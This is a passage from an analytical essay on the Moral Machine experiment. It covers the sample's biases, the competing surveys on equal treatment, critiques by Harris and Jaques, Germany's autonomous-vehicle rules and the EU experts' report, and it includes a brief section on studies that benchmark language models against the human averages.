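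These correlations are moderate, and the effects behind them can be small. For instance, a country whose rule of law was one standard deviation stronger had a preference for sparing legal crossers that was only about 3.4 percentage points higher.

### Who chose to play

Visitors came to the site because they had heard about it and wanted to play; they weren't recruited to represent their countries. Around 70% of those who gave their sex were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. The site had no Indonesian or Urdu version, so many people in Indonesia and Pakistan would have had to play in a foreign language or rely on the pictures. A huge sample doesn't solve this problem. The standard error of the age effect is only 0.0008, but that measures random error. Adding another ten million young, college-educated men would reduce it without making the sample more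 representative.

Awad and colleagues accept that policymakers shouldn't treat the results as the final word on what societies want. They defend the data mainly by noting that the answers match what was already known about the countries. If the data were mostly noise, people in culturally similar countries wouldn't give similar answers, and the strength of a country's rule of law wouldn't predict how its people treat jaywalkers.

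That is good evidence that the answers reflect real differences between countries, but much weaker evidence of how strong any preference is within a country. If young male graduates were overrepresented to the same degree everywhere, a ranking of countries could be about right even if every country's average was wrong. So the defence supports the claim that the Southern cluster favours the young more than the Eastern one does, but not that the public in either would save the young 74.5% of the time.

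Even the rankings are doubtful if different kinds of people played in different countries. In the article, Awad and colleagues suggest that people who live with inequality may come to treat rich and poor unequally, or that egalitarian norms influence both the level of inequality and how people treat rich and poor. They add in the supplement that people of higher status may be overrepresented in the sample, especially in unequal countries. The correlation with inequality could then come from who played, so it is poor evidence that the sample's bias does no harm.

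A more direct check covered only the United States. The researchers reweighted the American answers to match census data on age, sex, income and education, and only the weak preference for pedestrians changed much. This is reassuring about those four characteristics, but as the researchers acknowledge, the check isn't sufficient. It assumes that a woman who plays the Moral Machine thinks like women of the same age, income and education who don't, and it leaves 129 countries unchecked.

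They also argue that their users resemble the internet-savvy people most likely to adopt driverless cars early. That may well be true, and if so, their answers would help a carmaker predict what its first customers will accept. But another reason to ask the public was to learn whether people will tolerate these cars on their streets, which depends on pedestrians who may never buy one.

### A yardstick for language models

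The researchers made their data public, and others have used the averages to test large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 with the human results. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) extended the method to more models and successive versions of them.

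The largest of these tests appeared in January 2026. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 model configurations on 10,000 generated dilemmas with the same nine attributes. Configurations that reason at length before answering got only the first 5,000. Takemoto calculated nine AMCEs for each configuration and measured its distance from the human averages by squaring the nine differences, adding them up and taking the square root. A distance of 0.3 can mean that a model differs from people by 0.1 on every attribute, or by 0.3 on one attribute and not at all on the other eight.

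Larger models were closer to the human averages. The models ranged from 270 million to a trillion parameters (the adjustable values that a model learns in training), though the sizes of commercial models were estimates. Distance was proportional to size raised to the power −0.10, so a model ten times larger was about 21% closer. At that rate, a model would have to be about a thousand times larger to halve the distance. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length were closer than others of the same size, especially among the smaller ones. Newer models were no closer after Takemoto adjusted for size, but nearly all the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which left little time for a trend to show.

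Takemoto describes this as better "alignment with human preferences", but notes that the human data are mostly Western and that the average isn't a universal moral standard. Using the average as a target also has a more basic problem. Many people would consider it a decent policy for a model to always save people over pets, always save the larger group, and otherwise ignore who the victims are and what they were doing. But that model's distance from the averages in the table is 0.98, barely better than the 1.07 of a model that flips a coin every time. It does badly because it is more consistent than the average about pets and group size, and because it ignores age, status and the other factors. If it favoured executives over homeless people as strongly as the site's visitors did, its distance would fall to 0.91 and it would count as better aligned.

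## Whether the answers should guide carmakers and lawmakers

Many of the people who saved an executive over a homeless person on the Moral Machine would probably object to a law requiring every car to do the same. They couldn't say so there, because each dilemma forced them to choose between two groups. So we need to know whether the answers reflect what people want before asking whether carmakers and lawmakers should act on them.

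### Offering people equality

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Bigman and Gray, two psychologists at the University of North Carolina, reported three studies. For the first, they surveyed 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons who roughly matched their countries' populations in age, sex and ethnicity. Each question asked how to program driverless cars to treat a single attribute. They randomly assigned 1,129 participants to choose between two options, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The other 1,223 could also choose to treat men and women equally.

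Of those who had to pick a side, 87.7% saved the women. Of those who could choose equality, 97.9% did.

Only the first two options mentioned killing, which may have made the third more attractive. For the second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray therefore reworded it: the car would decide whom to kill "without considering whether it is a man or a woman". Most people still wanted cars to ignore sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). The exception was obeying the law, where 53.1% preferred to spare the law-abiding. Paulo and colleagues give the figures for age and number, which come from the supplement:

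| | Two options: saved the first group | Equality offered: chose equality | Equality reworded: chose equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women over men | 87.7% | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| The young over the old | 96.1% | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| More lives over fewer | 99.6% | 39.7% | 17.9% |

The first column is much more lopsided than the Moral Machine results, in which women survived only 56% of the time and the young 74.5%. When a question mentions only sex, even a very faint preference for women decides the answer. On the Moral Machine, that preference could be outweighed by who was crossing legally, who was inside the car and whether the car would have to swerve. So the result for sex is the most dramatic of the three, but it does little to undermine the Moral Machine's findings, which had already shown that preference to be weak.

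Age is more of a problem. Shariff and his co-authors had named sparing the young as a possible building block for machine ethics, but with the reworded option, 61.1% wanted cars to ignore age and 38.8% wanted them to save the young.

In the third study, 993 Americans chose between two cars. One based its decisions only on structural features, such as how many people were in danger and whether the car would have to swerve. The other also used personal features, such as age, sex and status. Of the participants, 89.9% chose the first car. But this was a forced choice too, so someone who wanted to favour children, but not men, women or the rich, had to accept all the personal features or none. The result is good evidence that people reject using all these features together, but not that nine in ten want cars to ignore age.

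"Equally" is also ambiguous. Paulo and colleagues point out that it could mean disregarding personal characteristics or choosing at random. The difference hardly matters when the choice is between one man and one woman, but it does when the choice is between five people and one. Giving every life the same weight saves the five, while tossing a coin kills them half the time. Participants who wanted to treat larger and smaller groups "equally" could have meant either.

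### The reply, and the sliders

Shariff, Awad and their colleagues replied in the same issue of *Nature* that dropping the word "kill" had made equality look better than it was. They suggested that an equally accurate option would have the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They also noted that on half the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower in the second study than in the first.

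That is a fair criticism of the first study, though the new wording may not explain the whole drop. The second study also used American workers on Mechanical Turk instead of the matched American and British samples. And for age, a clear majority still favored equality after a drop of 16 points.

The team also had its own unpublished data. After the 13 dilemmas, visitors to the Moral Machine could choose to explain their decisions on a page with nine sliders, one for each preference. The age slider, for example, had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and anyone who wanted cars to ignore age could put it in the middle. Awad and colleagues analysed the settings of the 585,531 users who had moved at least one slider, more than 99% of those who saw the page.

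The settings confirmed four strong preferences: for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and legal over illegal crossers. For four weak preferences (staying on course, pedestrians, fit people and women), the most common setting was equality. Status was the exception, because users had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but most often chose to treat everyone the same on the slider. Awad and colleagues suggested that the dilemmas may have revealed a bias that users would not want cars to act on.

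The problem is the sliders' starting positions. The site set each slider to a rough estimate of the user's preference, based on the dilemmas they had just completed. Because only two of those dilemmas were about age, the slider could easily lean towards the baby by chance, even for a user who didn't care about age. To register indifference, that user had to notice the lean and drag the slider back. Paulo and colleagues add that people may not like to contradict the choices they have just made.

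Awad and colleagues partly dealt with this by looking separately at the people who had moved each slider. For one of the nine sliders, that group was only 190,862 of the 585,531 people, so about two-thirds had kept the site's starting position. Even those who moved a slider may not have moved it far enough, since people tend to stay close to the starting point they are given. They had also selected themselves twice, first by choosing to play and then by choosing to explain themselves.

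The same flaw makes the result for status more convincing, because those sliders would mostly have started on the high-status side and users moved them to the middle anyway. The sliders are therefore good evidence that people don't want cars to favour the rich, but weak evidence that they want cars to favour the young.

Both teams' results suggest that people want cars to save more lives and to ignore sex, fitness and status. The teams' findings on age still differ. A representative survey with sliders that start in the middle would help resolve this, but there may be no settled opinion to find. Awad and colleagues suggest that the two methods may bring out different sides of preferences that people haven't yet made consistent.

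### Knowing public opinion without obeying it

Shariff and his co-authors have never argued that knowing what the public wants would settle the matter. In their 2018 article, they ask policymakers to be "at least cognizant" of public preferences, even if they don't follow them. Policymakers who overrule the public should be ready to explain why and to face the anger that may follow. According to Paulo and colleagues, Bonnefon has said that the experiment included status and fitness partly to make clear that nobody should blindly follow its results.

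The researchers sometimes want more than awareness. They have suggested that public preferences could break a tie when experts can't agree. That would give the public some power, though only to choose among options that at least some experts can defend.

The philosopher John Harris rejected the whole project in *The Immoral Machine* (2020). He argued that majorities can be wrong, and compared the experiment to deciding whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they prefer. This objection doesn't defeat the researchers' position, because they don't claim that a popular rule is a right one.

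Harris also complained that visitors answered instantly and without much information, as if playing a computer game. This would be a serious defect if the answers were treated as a referendum, but it matters less if they are used to forecast public anger, because people who read that a driverless car has killed a child will also react quickly and with few facts.

His objection about rights is harder to answer. He thinks the people in a driverless car have no right to have it automatically endanger innocent road users to avoid a risk to themselves. He cites an 1884 English case in which two shipwrecked sailors killed and ate their cabin boy to save their own lives and a third man's. The court still convicted them of murder. If a pedestrian has a right not to be sacrificed, she doesn't lose it because a majority would sacrifice her, so policymakers can't use public opinion to determine whether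 she has that right.

Paulo and colleagues reply that legislatures can change the law and that a general rule made in advance differs from a decision made in an emergency. Both points are true, but lawmakers who have time to think still owe an explanation to the people they put at risk.

A better reply is that the right can't be absolute. Every car puts pedestrians in some danger for its passengers' convenience, and no lane position is safe for everybody, as the statistical trolley problem shows. A workable version of Harris's principle might be that people who choose to ride should bear more of the risk than bystanders. Visitors to the Moral Machine gave this only weak support, sparing pedestrians over passengers 55% of the time.

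### A crash and a policy

The philosopher Abby Everett Jaques objects for a different reason in *Why the moral machine is a monster*. She argues that an algorithm is a policy, not a person, so a choice that looks acceptable in one crash may be terrible as a rule for every car. If cars always swerved away from children and into the elderly, she says, supermarket car parks would become so dangerous for older people that they would be shut out of public life. If cars always swerved onto the pavement to avoid people in the road, everyone would be safer walking in the road. A rule that disfavoured jaywalkers would amount to a death penalty for a minor offence. She would rather change the surroundings, for example with guardrails and better sightlines at crossings, and perhaps leave the remaining cases to chance.

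The car park is an exaggeration if these crashes are as rare as everyone expects. Suppose a country has ten million older people, and its cars must choose between a child and an older person 20 times a year. About ten older people die each year if the cars choose at random, and 20 die if the cars always save the child. Each older person's yearly risk rises from one in a million to one in 500,000, which is too small an increase to stop people from going to the shops.

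But all ten extra deaths would be among older people. A defender of the rule could answer that everybody is young first, so the rule, unlike one favouring the rich, treats people alike over a whole life. That answer works for today's children, but people who are already old when the rule begins would face the added risk without having been favoured when they were young.

Jaques doubts that the website measured opinion about policy, so saying that policymakers needn't follow public opinion doesn't answer her. The 2016 surveys partly support her because people who approved of a sacrifice were still reluctant to have the law require it. Bigman and Gray's first study supports her less. They asked how to program cars in general, and 96.1% of participants with only two options still chose to save the young. Asking about a policy wasn't enough to change the answer; people also needed an option to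 treat everyone equally. But participants in these studies were never shown who would gain and lose under a rule over many years.

The Moral Machine's question may be a reasonable way to predict outrage, because newspapers will report a particular crash with a particular victim, but it is a poor way to choose a rule for autonomous vehicles.

### What Germany decided

Germany had to choose rules before most other countries. Its transport minister appointed an ethics commission of lawyers, scientists, and industry and church representatives, led by a former constitutional judge, Udo Di Fabio. The commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) set out 20 rules. Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property, as the Moral Machine's visitors did. Rule 9 forbids any distinction by personal features, which include age, gender and "physical or mental constitution", according to a summary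 by iMOVE Australia. It doesn't rule out programming that reduces the number of injuries. It also forbids those who create traffic risks from sacrificing people who aren't involved, which is close to Harris's principle.

Shariff and his co-authors thought Rule 9 clashed with the public's strong preference for saving the young, while Bigman and Gray cited it as an example of the equality that people want. If the reworded survey is the better guide, most people agree with the rule and the clash is much smaller than it looked, although that survey covered Americans, not Germans. In Shariff and his co-authors' view, the commission was free to adopt the rule either way, as long as the government could defend it when a car killed a child.

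Parliament made both principles law in 2021. According to the bill, Germany needed its own legislation because there were no harmonised international rules. One clause, as translated by Paulo and colleagues, requires a driverless car's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority. If the car will harm somebody whatever it does, the system may not weigh lives by "personal characteristics". The number of people in danger isn't a personal characteristic, so the clause seems to leave open whether a car may save five people instead of one. Paulo and colleagues think the German regulation of such dilemmas is still ambiguous.

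### The European experts and the claim of influence

The year before Germany passed its law, a group of 14 experts chaired by Bonnefon advised the European Commission on the same questions. In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020) declined to say whom a car should hit. They argued that it may be unethical and illegal to let a car actively choose to collide with a particular person, and that it is hard to say when ordinary driving turns into a dilemma. They would accept whatever the car does in a dilemma if it distributed risk properly throughout the events leading up to the crash and had no reasonable way to avoid the situation.

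To distribute risk properly, self-driving cars should not put any category of road user in more danger than conventional cars do. Regulators may also require them to reduce existing inequalities in risk. If cyclists suffer a disproportionate share of deaths for the time they spend on the road, self-driving cars may have to slow down near them or give them more room, as long as total harm to other road users doesn't rise.

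These recommendations could change the judgment about the hypothetical car between a truck and a cyclist, where moving towards the bicycle lane saved one life overall but killed more cyclists. If cyclists were already at a disadvantage, the European experts would have a reason to leave the car where it was.

The experts would also let cars be more cautious around young children, because children move unpredictably. The same reasoning applies to wheelchair users, whose mobility is limited.

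In 2025 Rahwan and colleagues wrote that studies like theirs had informed policy recommendations and "subsequent legislations". As evidence of legislation they cite an article on the German law of 2021. But that law follows the commission's rules, and the government had adopted a plan to implement those rules on 23 August 2017, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. The Moral Machine results came out more than a year later. The law conflicts with what the site's visitors chose on age. It matches their preference for humans over animals, but the commission had already adopted that priority before the results came out. The 2016 surveys appeared in time for the commission to read them, but they were about passengers, and the clause on unavoidable harm doesn't single out passengers.

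The recommendations Rahwan and colleagues cite include those of the European experts, who have an obvious connection to the team because Bonnefon chaired their group. But the experts cited the 2016 and 2018 studies only to describe and define a dilemma. When they argued that no category of road user should end up in more danger, they cited the team's 2019 article on the statistical trolley problem, alongside work by the transport researcher Noah Goodall. So the team's idea about risk seems to have influenced the recommendations more than the public's answers did.

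"Informed" is a fair word if it means that the studies helped make dilemmas a subject that official experts had to address. Nothing in the German clause or the European recommendations suggests that anyone changed a rule because of the public's answers. Any influence on carmakers is even harder to trace because, as Rahwan and colleagues admit, technology companies rarely disclose how they use behavioural research.
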